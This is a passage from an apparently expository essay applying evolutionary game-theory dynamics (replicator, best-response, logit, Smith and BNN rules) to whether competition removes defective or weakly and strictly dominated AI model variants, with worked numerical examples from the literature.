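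4. The trusting share can only rise from 0.8 to 1, so its logarithm rises by −ln(0.8), or 0.223, over all future time. The log-ratio of the models therefore falls by −ln(0.8)/0.1, or about 2.23, and no further.
5. The ratio of defective to sound models started at 1, so it ends at e^(−2.23), or 0.107. The defective share is 0.107/1.107, or about 9.7%.

The path looks like this:

| Time | Users who check | Defective models |
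|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 21% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 13% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 9.7% |

If 20% of users had kept checking, the defect would have had a steady margin of 0.2, the same as padding, and would have fallen to 1% in 23 units. Instead, users stopped checking before it had fallen that far.

The same steps work for other numbers. If checking costs k, the defect costs d when a user finds it, and a share c₀ of users check at first, the ratio of defective to sound models ends at its starting value times (1 − c₀)^(d/k). With d = 1 and half of the models defective at first:

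| Users checking at first | Cost of checking | Defective models in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 9.7% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The final share is positive in every row, but halving the cost of checking reduces it from 9.7% to 1.1% because users abandon checking more slowly.

### When the exposing situation lasts

Weibull's textbook contains a general result of this kind for the replicator dynamic. If one strategy weakly dominates another and does strictly better than it against some third strategy, then the dominated strategy, the third strategy, or both die out. In the example, the defect and the checkers cannot both last, and the checkers die out first.

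Weibull also gives an example within a single population. Of its three strategies, the second does worse than the first only against the third, and the first strictly dominates the third. As the third strategy disappears, the payoff difference between the first two goes to zero. The second can end with any share between zero and one, depending on where the population started.

The outcome is different if the behaviour creates the situation that exposes it. A negotiating agent might do as well as its rival with everyone except copies of itself, with whom it deadlocks and loses 1. Its disadvantage then equals its share of the population. Weibull uses a game with this structure to show that a weakly dominated strategy can disappear, since the exposing situation lasts as long as the strategy does. But the decline is slow because the disadvantage shrinks with the share. Starting from half of the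 population, the agent takes about 103 units of time to fall to 1%, compared with 23 for padded, and about 1,000 to fall to 0.1%.

*Evolutionary selection against iteratively weakly dominated strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives broader sufficient conditions for weakly dominated strategies to go extinct, under a class of imitation dynamics that includes the replicator dynamic. It applies them to price competition between two firms and to auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the bid. So weak domination does not by itself imply survival, and one has to track the situations in which the dominated strategy does worse.

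### Refusing money in the ultimatum game

The best-known case of a surviving weakly dominated behaviour comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing a positive offer is weakly dominated, since it loses the responder money if such an offer arrives and makes no difference otherwise. Standard theory therefore predicts that proposers will offer next to nothing and responders will accept, but in the first of many experiments, the most common offer was half.

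In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) simulated the game with the replicator dynamic. Proposers could offer from 1 to all 40 of the available units, and each responder had a minimum acceptable offer in the same range. When every strategy started out equally common, proposers settled on an offer of 9 units, a little over 20%. Many responders would have accepted less, but enough would have refused that lower offers were unprofitable.

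A simplified version with two possible offers shows how this happens. A high offer gives each side 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts it, and gives both nothing if the responder refuses. High offers therefore earn proposers more as long as over a third of responders refuse low ones. Responders who refuse lose 1 each time they get a low offer, so on average they earn less than those who accept, by an amount equal to the share of low offers. If half of proposers make high offers at first and 70% of responders refuse low ones, Gale and colleagues' equations predict that low offers will die out while about half of responders would still refuse them. After that, both kinds of responder earn the same.

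In the checker example, checking would have disappeared even if every model had been sound. Here, refusing a low offer reduces the refuser's payoff, but the refusals eliminate low offers. An AI purchasing agent that rejected every unfavourable offer could survive in the same way if sellers learned to stop making such offers to it.

An obvious objection is that real populations are noisy. A few low offers will always turn up, and they should keep some pressure on the responders who refuse them. Gale and colleagues report that Samuelson and Zhang had already shown that noise does not necessarily eliminate weakly dominated strategies. To see what it does in the ultimatum game, they let a fixed fraction of each population confuse the game with another one and learn a random strategy. The final offers, out of 40, were:

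| | 10% of responders err | 1% of responders err | 0.1% of responders err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of proposers err | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% of proposers err | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.1% of proposers err | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Whether refusals persist depends mainly on the ratio of the two error rates. Proposers' errors produce low offers, which put refusers at a disadvantage, while responders' errors keep producing new refusers. In the version with two offers, when both error rates are small, refusals can persist only if the responders' rate is more than about 5.8 times the proposers' rate. Gale and colleagues argue that responders probably do make more errors, because people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and a responder facing tiny offers has little to lose. When they made error rates depend on the stakes, the offer settled at 9 for all sixteen combinations of settings they tried from the same starting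 point.

The exact figure of 20% means little because, as Gale and colleagues warn, it changes with the assumptions about the errors. They also expect the standard prediction to hold over extremely long periods, when random shocks can move a population from one resting point to another. The simplified game has limits too. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that such reductions are more useful when related explicitly to the full game. But the simulations with 40 offers show the same pattern without relying on the reduction.

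### Drift after selection has stopped

Once nobody checks, sound and defective models earn the same, so any mixture of the two is a resting point. The defect ended at 9.7% because of where the populations started, and nothing keeps it at that level. In *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, Binmore and Samuelson (1999) study connected sets of resting points like this one. They find that whether such a set is stable can depend critically on small disturbances, which they call *drift*, and argue that a model of the process has to include them.

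Suppose that developers in the example replace 1% of all models per unit of time with fresh ones, half of which have the defect. If the defect were padding, selection would easily outweigh this inflow. But because no checkers are left in the example, selection does not counter the inflow, and the defective share rises from 9.7% to about 35% after 100 units. Selection would not counter an inflow of sound models either, so the share would fall.

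A few remaining checks still select against the defect, but only weakly. If one user in a thousand always checks and no new defects arrive, the defect declines at a rate of 0.001 and takes about 2,400 time units to fall from 9.7% to 1%.

### Rules that reward honesty only in rare cases

Weak domination can also undermine rules meant to make honesty the best strategy. Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, examine Tomas Sjöström's 1994 scheme for getting a group to reveal its preferences. Each person reports their own preferences and those of two neighbours. Anyone whose report about a neighbour contradicts the neighbour's own report gets nothing, so people have a strong reason to match their neighbours' reports.

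A person's report about themselves affects their own outcome only if the other reports conflict on every point where they could agree. In that case telling the truth earns more than lying, and otherwise both earn the same. Lying about oneself is therefore weakly dominated, and a group of perfectly rational people would tell the truth. But such total conflict leaves at least one of the others with nothing, so people learn to avoid it, and telling the truth then no longer earns more than lying.

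Cabrales and Ponti prove that under monotone dynamics the group can settle on false reports, and in a simplified version it can do so even after starting far from that outcome. Under the best-response dynamic the group always settles on truthful reports, because choosers respond fully to even the smallest difference in payoff. A system in which AIs report on one another would have the same weakness if it penalised lies only when all the reports conflicted.

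### Choosers who remember past failures

The defect survives partly because, under the replicator dynamic, the variants' shares change only in response to the current payoff gap. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2012) studies choosers who add up all of each variant's past payoffs and copy the variants with high totals. Payoffs then determine how fast the growth rates change, so the shares can keep changing even after the payoff gap fades.

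In the checker example, the payoff gaps add up to 2.23 over time. Under the ordinary replicator dynamic, the log-ratio of defective to sound models falls by 2.23 in total. If choosers use accumulated payoffs, the log-ratio instead falls without end, eventually at a rate of 2.23 per unit of time, so the defect goes extinct even though nobody has checked for a long time.

Laraki and Mertikopoulos prove that this holds for every weakly dominated strategy, however the other players behave, provided that choosers start with little or no bias towards any variant. A large bias can let a weakly dominated strategy survive. The theorem does not cover strategies that become weakly dominated only after others have disappeared, because such a strategy may have built up momentum while the others were present.

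The stronger assumption is that choosers never forget. Laraki and Mertikopoulos acknowledge that models of learning usually give old observations less weight, whereas their choosers keep counting them. If the accumulated record fades by 10% per unit of time, the log-ratio falls by 22.3 in total, and the surviving share is too small to matter. If the record fades by 50% per unit, the total fall is 4.46, and the defect keeps 1.1% of the market. Long memories can therefore make up for vanished checks, but buyers who compare only the latest results have little memory of this kind.

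### Faults that competition seldom exposes

Many worrying faults in AI systems would appear only in unusual conditions, such as a financial crisis, an attack by a skilled adversary or an unsupervised task. If those conditions have never occurred, a long record of commercial success is no evidence that competition has removed these faults.

If the conditions in which a fault loses are rare but occur steadily, the fault declines very slowly, as it did with the purchasing agent whose circular preferences traders seldom exploited. The payoff table may have no column for those conditions. If the fault appears in one use out of 10,000, a log of 5,000 uses has a 61% chance of containing no instances of it.

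Competition can also remove the conditions that expose a fault, as it removed the checkers. In the earlier example of safety testing, developers who skipped the tests earned 3 more than those who ran them, so testing died out. Suppose 99% of developers test at first, and half of all model variants have a fault that lowers their payoff by 1 when a developer tests them and has no effect otherwise. The formula from the checker example gives a final ratio of faulty to fault-free models of 0.01^(1/3), or 0.215, so the fault remains in about 18% of models after testing has disappeared.

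## When variants grow in proportion to their success

The defective models in the last section survived because their disadvantage faded as users stopped checking. A strictly dominated variant has a disadvantage in every state, so it cannot survive this way. Under the replicator dynamic, it dies out if the rivals that dominate it are present at the start. Akin proved this in 1980 for symmetric two-player games, as Weibull recounts, and Viossat gives a short proof that also covers blends and more general settings.

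### The proof for the replicator dynamic

The dominated variant is q, and the blend that strictly dominates it gives weight pᵢ to each rival i. The blend's payoff is F_p = p₁F₁ + … + pₙFₙ. If a single rival dominates q, that rival has all the weight.

1. The gap F_p − F_q is positive in every state and changes continuously as the shares change. The set of possible states is *compact*, which here means that it is bounded and includes its own edges, where some variants are absent. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its lowest value somewhere in the set. The gap is positive there too, so its lowest value is a fixed positive number, ε.
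2. Let w = p₁ ln x₁ + … + pₙ ln xₙ − ln x_q. Under the replicator equation, each logarithm changes at a rate equal to that variant's payoff minus the average. The weights add up to one, so the average cancels, as it did in the log-ratio identity, and w rises at a rate of F_p − F_q. That is at least ε.
3. So w grows without limit. The logarithm of a share is never above zero, so w can grow without limit only if ln x_q falls without limit, which means that q's share tends to zero.

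The proof also shows that q's share at time t is at most K e^(−εt), where K depends on the starting shares and equals 1 if all the variants start out equal. With equal starting shares, the bound for padded, whose ε is 0.2, falls to 1% after about 23 units of time, as before. The generalist that earns 2.4 against specialists earning 4 and 1 trails the equal blend by 0.1, so its share must fall below 1% after about 46 units.

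Compactness matters in the first step because a gap can be positive at every moment and still add up to very little. If the gap at time t were 1/(1 + t)², it would add up to 1 over all future time, and a variant that started at half of the population would fall only to about 27% of the population. For the defective models, the gap was zero at one edge of the set, where no users check.

Viossat's proof allows the opponents' behaviour to follow any path within a compact set, so the dominated variant dies out even if its competitors' behaviour cycles forever.

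It also covers the reverse case, in which one variant strictly dominates a blend of others. Viossat gives this example, with payoffs to the row variant:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Variant 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Variant 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Variant 3 strictly dominates an equal blend of variants 1 and 2, which earns 1.5, 1.5 and 0 against variants 1, 2 and 3 respectively. It doesn't dominate variant 1 or variant 2 alone, and either of those two may take over the whole population. The theorem implies only that variants 1 and 2 cannot both keep a lasting share.

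### Other growth rules

Few markets turn payoffs into growth exactly as the replicator equation does. A firm with twice the revenue may grow more than twice as fast, or less. If a single rival dominates the variant, this affects only how fast the variant dies out, as long as the dynamic is monotone, meaning that higher payoffs always bring higher growth rates. The rival then always grows faster than the variant. If growth rates also vary continuously with the state, we can repeat the proof using them in place of payoffs, because the gap between the two growth rates is positive everywhere on a compact set and so has a positive minimum.

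For plain and padded, three monotone rules give:

| Growth rate depends on | Plain's lead in growth rate | Time for padded to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff squared | 0.36 | 13 |
| Payoff | 0.20 | 23 |
| Square root of payoff | 0.106 | 44 |

Viossat credits this result to Nachbar's *"Evolutionary" Selection Dynamics in Games* (1990). It is useful because we rarely know the growth rule in a real market, and the result requires only that higher payoffs bring faster growth.

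Domination by a blend is harder to handle, because a monotone rule ranks individual variants correctly but need not do so for blends. Samuelson and Zhang therefore defined a narrower class, the *aggregate monotonic* dynamics, in which a blend with a higher payoff also grows faster. A blend's growth rate here is the weighted average of its members' rates. These dynamics eliminate variants that lose only to a blend. But Samuelson and Zhang also showed that in two-player games every dynamic in the class is the replicator dynamic running at a variable speed, so the extension adds little to the original theorem.

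### Variants that depend on a doomed variant

Elimination can proceed in rounds. Suppose a third assistant, the condenser, shortens other assistants' padded text. It earns 0.9 plus half the padded assistant's market share, while the plain assistant still earns 1.0 and the padded one 0.8. The condenser beats the plain assistant whenever the padded one has more than 20% of the market, so the plain assistant does not dominate it.

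If each assistant starts with a third of the market, the condenser's share first rises, reaching about 45% by time 7. But padded loses ground to plain throughout. Once padded's share is below 10%, the condenser trails plain by at least 0.05, and from then on the proof applies to the condenser too. Its share falls to 1% at about time 56.

The general argument relies on payoffs changing continuously. A variant that is strictly dominated once certain others are gone is therefore also strictly dominated when those others are rare enough. The first round of elimination makes them that rare after some finite time, and then the second round can begin. With finitely many variants, the rounds eventually end. In some games only one strategy per player is left, and Nachbar proved that play in these games converges to that outcome under a broad class of dynamics that includes the replicator dynamic.

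Weibull points out that this is surprising because, in classical game theory, several rounds of elimination require players to know each other's payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on. Here the choosers need no such knowledge. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) uses the single-rival version of the procedure to describe the long-run behaviour of learning agents.

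This kind of forecast is less reliable in its later rounds. The condenser takes more than twice as long to disappear as padded does in the market of two, and it disappears only if padded stays rare. If a large customer insisted on padded text and kept padded's share at 25%, the condenser would earn 1.025 and drive out plain.

### Diminishing returns favour a steady, mediocre variant

Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, worked out when selection removes variants that lose only to a blend. Suppose each variant's share grows at a percentage rate of f(payoff) minus the population average of f, where f is an increasing function. In the replicator dynamic, f is a straight line. If f is *convex*, meaning that an extra unit of payoff adds at least as much growth at high payoffs as at low ones, every strictly dominated variant dies out. If f isn't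 convex, in some games a strictly dominated variant survives from a large set of starting points.

The positive half follows from the earlier proof. For a convex function, the average of f over several payoffs is at least f of their average. So the blend's average growth rate is at least f(F_p), which is greater than f(F_q), and the rest of the proof still holds.

With diminishing returns, the first inequality is reversed. A specialist that earns 4 in good times and 1 in bad times grows less than it would if it always earned its average payoff, while a variant that always earns 2.4 has no such loss. Viossat (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Dominated Strategies*, compares this to attitudes towards risk. Someone who gets less satisfaction from each extra unit of money prefers a sure sum to a gamble with a slightly higher average.

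Viossat's proof of the negative half uses exactly this situation. Let the market alternate between situation 1, where the first specialist earns 4 and the second 1, and situation 2, where the payoffs are reversed. Each situation lasts equally long. Every specialist then spends half of its time earning 4 and half earning 1, and the average growth terms are:

| f | Each specialist | Generalist (always 2.4) | Generalist's fate |
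|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff squared | 8.5 | 5.76 | Dies out |
| Payoff | 2.5 | 2.4 | Dies out |
| Square root of payoff | 1.5 | 1.549 | Takes over |
| Logarithm of payoff | 0.693 | 0.875 | Takes over |

Under the square-root rule, the logarithm of the ratio of the generalist's share to either specialist's rises by an average of 0.049 per unit of time. Starting from a third of the market, the generalist reaches 99% after about 107 units, even though an equal blend of the two specialists earns more in every state. For any f that is not convex, some pair of payoffs and a steady payoff just below their average give the same result.

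The generalist in this example could be a useful all-rounder, but it could also be an assistant that hedges every answer so heavily that nobody is delighted with it or cancels because of it.

Viossat imposes the alternation from outside, but a population can also produce it by itself. Hofbauer and Weibull added a steady fourth variant to a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which each of three specialists beats one of the other two and loses to the other. Under the replicator dynamic, the specialists settle into equal shares and the fourth variant dies out. But if f is not convex, there are payoffs for which the population can keep swinging from one specialist to the next, and the fourth variant then keeps a lasting share.

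The theorem establishes that a dominated variant can survive in some games under diminishing returns, but a particular market may not be one of them. Under the square-root rule, a generalist earning 2.2 would have a growth term of 1.483 against the specialists' 1.5 and would die out. The generalist dies out if it earns less than 2.25, compared with 2.5 under the replicator dynamic. If customers are always split evenly between the two situations, both specialists earn a steady 2.5 and the generalist loses under any increasing f. It gains from diminishing returns only when customers' demands shift together, for example when nearly everyone wants code one year and prose the next.

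### Selection in batches

So far, shares have changed continuously. But selection can also happen in batches, as when a developer releases one model a quarter or a company reviews its suppliers once a year. The simplest batch version of the replicator dynamic multiplies each variant's numbers by its payoff in every round, then recalculates the shares.

If the two situations alternate from round to round, a specialist grows by a factor of 4 in one round and 1 in the next, or 4 over two rounds. The generalist grows by a factor of 2.4 in each round, or 5.76 over two. If it starts with a third of the market, it has 42% after two rounds and 95% after twenty. In continuous time, the same payoffs would drive it out.

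This is because growth factors multiply from one round to the next, so total growth depends on the sum of their logarithms, and the logarithm has diminishing returns. Selection in batches therefore behaves like continuous selection with f equal to the logarithm of the payoff. A generalist only has to beat the specialists' geometric mean, √(4 × 1) = 2, rather than their ordinary average of 2.5.

Most markets are less volatile than this because many customers renew whatever happens. Biologists represent this part of growth by a *background fitness*, a constant C added to every payoff. Over two rounds, the factors are then (C + 4)(C + 1) for a specialist and (C + 2.4)² for the generalist:

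| Background fitness | Specialist, two rounds | Generalist, two rounds | Generalist's fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.76 | Takes over |
| 8.8 | 125.44 | 125.44 | Keeps its place |
| 10 | 154 | 153.76 | Dies out |
| 100 | 10,504 | 10,485.76 | Dies out |

When background fitness is larger, a smaller fraction of the market changes hands in each round. With C at 10, the generalist loses so narrowly that its share takes about 5,000 rounds to fall from a third of the market to 1%, or 1,250 years at one release a quarter.

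When a single rival dominates a variant, updating in batches does not stop selection from removing that variant. Plain grows by a larger factor than padded in every round, whatever the background fitness C. If C is zero, the ratio of padded to plain falls by a fifth each round, and padded reaches 1% in 21 rounds.

### A loser that the best responders cannot remove

Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, showed that a dominated variant can survive selection in batches. Their game also resembles rock-paper-scissors. Each of three specialists earns 2.35 against the one it beats, 1 against itself and 0 against the one that beats it. A fourth variant, D, earns 1.1 against any specialist and 0 against itself, while each specialist earns 0.1 against D. An equal blend of the specialists earns about 1.117 against any specialist and 0.1 against D, so it strictly dominates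 D, and D is never the best choice, whatever the mix of variants.

When D is rare, the specialists' shares swing more and more widely until one specialist has nearly the whole market. Its members then mostly meet each other and earn about 1. The specialist that beats them earns far more, but it is too rare to raise the average much. D earns 1.1, which is above average, so its share grows. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that D's share tends to zero only if the three specialists start with exactly equal shares.

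They then replaced the specialists with optimisers, who always play the best response to the previous round's population. D and the optimisers persist in equal numbers. An optimiser meeting another optimiser earns 1, because both have made the same choice, while D earns 1.1 against either choice. In a population that is half optimisers and half D, both earn 0.55. If optimisers become more common, D earns more than they do and catches up. Shortening the rounds doesn't change this, because the optimisers still respond one round late.

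Dekel and Scotchmer also found that dominated strategies such as D die out even in discrete time if variants can themselves be blends. In the earlier market, a vendor might sell a bundle that sends each job to one of the two specialists at random. The bundle earns 2.5 in both situations and grows by a factor of 6.25 over two rounds, compared with 5.76 for the generalist. Because this single rival dominates the generalist, the shape of f and the size of the batches no longer matter.

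### How small the steps must be

Cabrales and Sobel (1992), in *On the Limit Points of Discrete Selection Dynamics*, reconciled the discrete and continuous results. By Viossat's account of their theorem, if background fitness is high enough, the batch version of the replicator dynamic eliminates a variant dominated by a blend, as the continuous version does. The level required may depend on the game, the variant and the blend.

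The order matters because no single level works for every game. The generalist that earns 2.4 dies out if C is above 8.8, but one that earns 2.49 dies out only if C is above 110. The closer a variant comes to the blend's payoff, the smaller the steps have to be. Steps that shrink over time also work if their sizes add up to infinity, as they do when the steps are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite total, so selection could effectively stop before the variant dies out.

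Replacing only part of the population in each round has a similar effect. Viossat reports that Björnerstedt and colleagues found in 1996 that, in a given game, enough overlap between generations eliminates strictly dominated strategies. A developer that keeps its old models on sale alongside each new release is closer to the conditions of the continuous theorem than one that replaces everything at once.

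The form of the update matters as well as its size. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three batch rules that all approach the replicator dynamic as the step size shrinks. One is the biological rule used above, and another describes people copying neighbours with higher payoffs. The third, *exponential weights*, comes from machine learning. It multiplies each share by e^(δ × payoff), where δ is the step size, then rescales the shares to add up to one.

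Under exponential weights, the logarithm of the ratio of two shares changes by exactly the step size δ times the payoff gap. The proof for the replicator dynamic therefore works at any step size, even for variants that lose only to a blend of other variants. With δ at 1, a specialist's weight grows over two rounds by a factor of e^5, about 148, and the generalist's by e^4.8, about 122, so the generalist loses.

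Large steps cause a different problem for exponential weights. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied a game with two variants, neither of them dominated, in which each does better when it is rare. The replicator dynamic and the biological rule always settle at a stable mixture. Exponential weights overshoot once the steps are large enough, and the shares then either alternate between two values or become chaotic, with tiny differences in the starting shares leading to very different paths. One could then predict which variants will disappear but not the shares of those that remain.

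### What to check before relying on elimination

Anyone who wants to use these theorems to forecast that competition will remove a behaviour should check the following:

- **The margin.** The rival or blend must lead in every state that the population can approach, including those where some variants or situations have vanished. Payoffs must not drift in a way that lets the lead fade to nothing.
- **The growth rule.** A higher selection payoff must always mean faster percentage growth. If padded spreads faster because it comes preinstalled, either the dynamic is not monotone or somebody has left preinstallation out of the payoff.
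- **Blends.** If only a blend dominates the behaviour, one also needs to know whether growth has diminishing returns, how much of the market moves in each round, and whether demand swings as a whole. A single product that does what the blend does makes these questions unnecessary.
- **The time available.** The theorems concern the limit, and a narrow margin can put that limit centuries away.
- **The starting population.** The dominating rival must be present, and for a blend so must every variant in it, since nobody can imitate or inherit an absent strategy, as Cabrales (2000) notes in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*. A tiny starting share is enough for the theorem but causes a delay. If plain starts at one in a million, padded needs 92 units of time to fall to 1% instead of 23.

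Choosers who search for unused options could introduce a rival variant that was missing, but their searching can also let dominated variants survive. Hofbauer and Sandholm caution that we seldom know exactly how choosers revise their choices.

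## When choosers search for better options themselves

The growth rules in the last section can only enlarge or shrink shares that already exist. Buyers of AI systems can also read a list of products, test one that nobody they know uses, and switch to it. Such buyers get rid of dominated variants faster if they always find the best option, but if they accept any improvement on what they have, a strictly dominated variant can last for ever.

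### Choosers who always find the best option

Under the best-response dynamic, each chooser reconsiders once per unit of time on average and switches to whichever variant earns most at that moment. Write Bᵢ for the fraction of reconsidering choosers who pick variant i. Then

dxᵢ/dt = Bᵢ − xᵢ

A strictly dominated variant is never the best choice, so its Bᵢ is zero and its share decays as e^(−t). Padded starts at 50% and falls to 1% when e^t = 50, which takes about 3.9 units of time. A unit is the average time between a chooser's reviews, so the fall would take nearly four years among buyers who review their software once a year.

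The domination margin does not affect this speed, so padded would disappear just as fast if it earned 0.999 to plain's 1.0. The rule also removes variants that lose only to a blend, such as the generalist that earns 2.4, because they are never the best choice. Plain does not have to be in use at the start, since choosers search the whole list.

All this assumes that choosers can detect any difference in payoff, however small. If padded's payoff rose from 0.999 to 1.001, every chooser who reconsidered would pick padded instead of plain, but few buyers can measure payoffs that precisely.

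### Choosers who make mistakes

The *logit rule* allows for error. A chooser picks variant i with probability proportional to e^(Fᵢ/η), where Fᵢ is the variant's payoff and η is the noise level. This amounts to adding a random error to each payoff and picking the variant with the highest total. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the standard deviation of the error as about 1.28η.

With only plain and padded on offer, a chooser picks padded with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.2/η)), and padded's share settles at that level:

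| Noise η | Standard deviation of the error | Padded's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 2 in a billion |
| 0.05 | 0.064 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.128 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.256 | 27% |

Adding other products to the market changes both shares but not their ratio. With noise of 0.1, padded ends up with e^(−2), or 13.5%, of plain's share.

Sandholm (2015) points out in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* that the same equations can describe choosers who make no mistakes but have different tastes. The 12% might be people who like padding, in which case padding is not dominated for them. Market shares alone cannot show whether these choosers are making mistakes or have different tastes.

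Hofbauer and Sandholm regard survival through error as trivial, because the logit rule sends some choosers to every variant on the list. Randomly reintroducing lost variants would have a similar effect. Hofbauer and Sandholm wanted to know whether a dominated variant can survive without error or reintroduction.

### Two rules for finding an improvement

In the *Smith dynamic*, a chooser picks a variant at random from the full list and compares its current payoff with that of the variant now in use. If the candidate earns more, the chooser switches at a rate equal to the gain. Writing [z]₊ for z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and summing over all variants j, we get

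dxᵢ/dt = Σ xⱼ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊

M. J. Smith introduced this dynamic in 1984 to describe how drivers change routes through a road network. A version of the replicator dynamic uses the same comparison, but the chooser finds a candidate option by meeting one of its users.

In the *Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic*, or BNN, the chooser compares the candidate with the population average A instead:

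dxᵢ/dt = [Fᵢ − A]₊ − xᵢ Σ [Fⱼ − A]₊

In 1950, George Brown and John von Neumann proposed a rule in which choosers compare an option's payoff with the population average. John Nash used a step-by-step version of it to prove that equilibria exist. Sandholm finds the Smith rule more credible as a description of behaviour, because a chooser needs to know only two payoffs, while the population average is hard to find out.

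Both rules remove padded when plain is the only alternative. Under the Smith dynamic, each padded user leaves at a rate of 0.2. Under BNN, that rate is plain's lead over the average, which is 0.2 times padded's share, so users leave more slowly as padded gets rarer.

| Dynamic | Time for padded to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|
| Best response | 3.9 |
| Smith | 20 |
| Replicator | 23 |
| BNN | 490 |

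The best-response figure counts reviews and the others depend on the scale of the payoffs, so the figures are not quite comparable. But padded does not keep a lasting share of this market under any of these rules.

### Hofbauer and Sandholm's four conditions

Hofbauer and Sandholm required only that a dynamic meet four conditions, so that their result would not depend on one formula. Vᵢ is the rate of change of variant i's share, and V, F and x are the full lists of rates, payoffs and shares. A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which no chooser could earn more by switching.

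- *Continuity*: small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in the rates. In symbols, V = g(F, x), and g never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in F and x.
- *Positive correlation*: unless the shares are at rest, higher payoffs tend to go with faster growth. If V ≠ 0, then V₁F₁ + … + VₙFₙ > 0.
- *Nash stationarity*: the shares rest only where nobody could gain by switching. If V = 0, then x is a Nash equilibrium.
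- *Innovation*: an unused variant enters if it is currently the best choice. If x is not a Nash equilibrium, xᵢ = 0 and no variant earns more than i, then Vᵢ > 0.

| Dynamic | Continuity | Positive correlation | Nash stationarity | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Best response | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smith | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

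The replicator dynamic fails the last two conditions because a population that uses only padded never switches to plain, although everyone would gain by doing so. The best-response dynamic fails continuity because it jumps when two payoffs cross.

Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that for every dynamic that meets all four conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated variant survives from most starting points, with its share never dropping below some fixed positive level. The starting points where this may fail lie in a set that one can make as small as one likes before choosing the game.

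The dominating rival in their game is a single variant. In the last section, one such rival, if present from the start, was enough to eliminate a variant under any monotone rule, whatever the size of the steps or the shape of the returns. When choosers search, such a rival no longer guarantees that the variant is eliminated.

### Rock, paper, scissors and a feeble twin

The construction begins with a game that never settles. Berger and Hofbauer (2004), in *Irrational Behavior in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash Dynamics*, found the first example for BNN, using rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, −3 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Hofbauer and Sandholm extended it to the Smith dynamic and related rules, and did their numerical work with a loss of −2. Their payoffs to the row variant are as follows, where d is the domination margin:

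| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twin | −2 − d | 1 − d | −d | −d |

Without the twin, the only Nash equilibrium has a third of the population on each variant. If rock rises to 36% and the other two fall to 32% each, paper earns −0.28, rock −0.32 and scissors −0.40. Under the Smith dynamic, rock then gains about 0.026 per unit of time from scissors users and loases about 0.014 to paper, so it keeps growing even though it is already above its equilibrium share. Small departures from the even mix therefore get larger. Paths that start near the edges, where some variant is almost absent, move inwards, and the shares end up circling on a loop between the even mix and the edges.

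*The identical twin.* Now add the twin with d = 0, so that it always earns what scissors earns. Choosers who search the list come across scissors and its twin equally often and find them equally attractive, so both gain users at the same rate. Each user of either one is also equally likely to leave, so the more common one loses more users, and the gap between their shares shrinks until they are equal. Under the replicator dynamic, by contrast, the ratio of identical twins' shares stays fixed, by the log-ratio identity.

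*The feeble twin.* Finally, make d slightly positive, so that scissors strictly dominates the twin. Suppose that d = 0.1, paper has 60% of the population, rock and scissors have 20% each, and nobody uses the twin:

| | Current payoff | Users gained per unit of time from rock and paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1.0 | – |
| Paper | −0.2 | – |
| Scissors | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Twin | 0.1 | 0.40 |

The twin is worse than scissors but much better than what most choosers have, so it gains users almost as fast as scissors does. Its users then switch to scissors at a rate of only 0.1. If the margin is small, the cycle repeats before many of them have left, and the twin gains new users as choosers again abandon rock and paper.

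We can prove this by continuity. With identical twins, the loop attracts the paths around it, so we can enclose it in a region whose boundary the shares cross only inwards. If we lower the twin's payoff a little, the rates of change shift only a little, so the shares still cross the boundary inwards everywhere. They therefore stay near the old loop, where scissors and its twin are about equally common. At some point in each lap, the two together make up more than a third of the population, so the twin makes up more than a sixth. With a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, Hofbauer and Sandholm can raise that sixth to any level below a half.

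The step fails for the best-response dynamic because even the smallest positive d makes every reconsidering chooser who would otherwise have split between the two choose scissors.

### A game that makes every such rule cycle

Rock-paper-scissors does not cycle under every dynamic that meets the four conditions, so Hofbauer and Sandholm built a different game, the *hypnodisk*, to prove the general theorem. It has three variants, so we can picture each state as a point in a triangle with the even mix at the centre.

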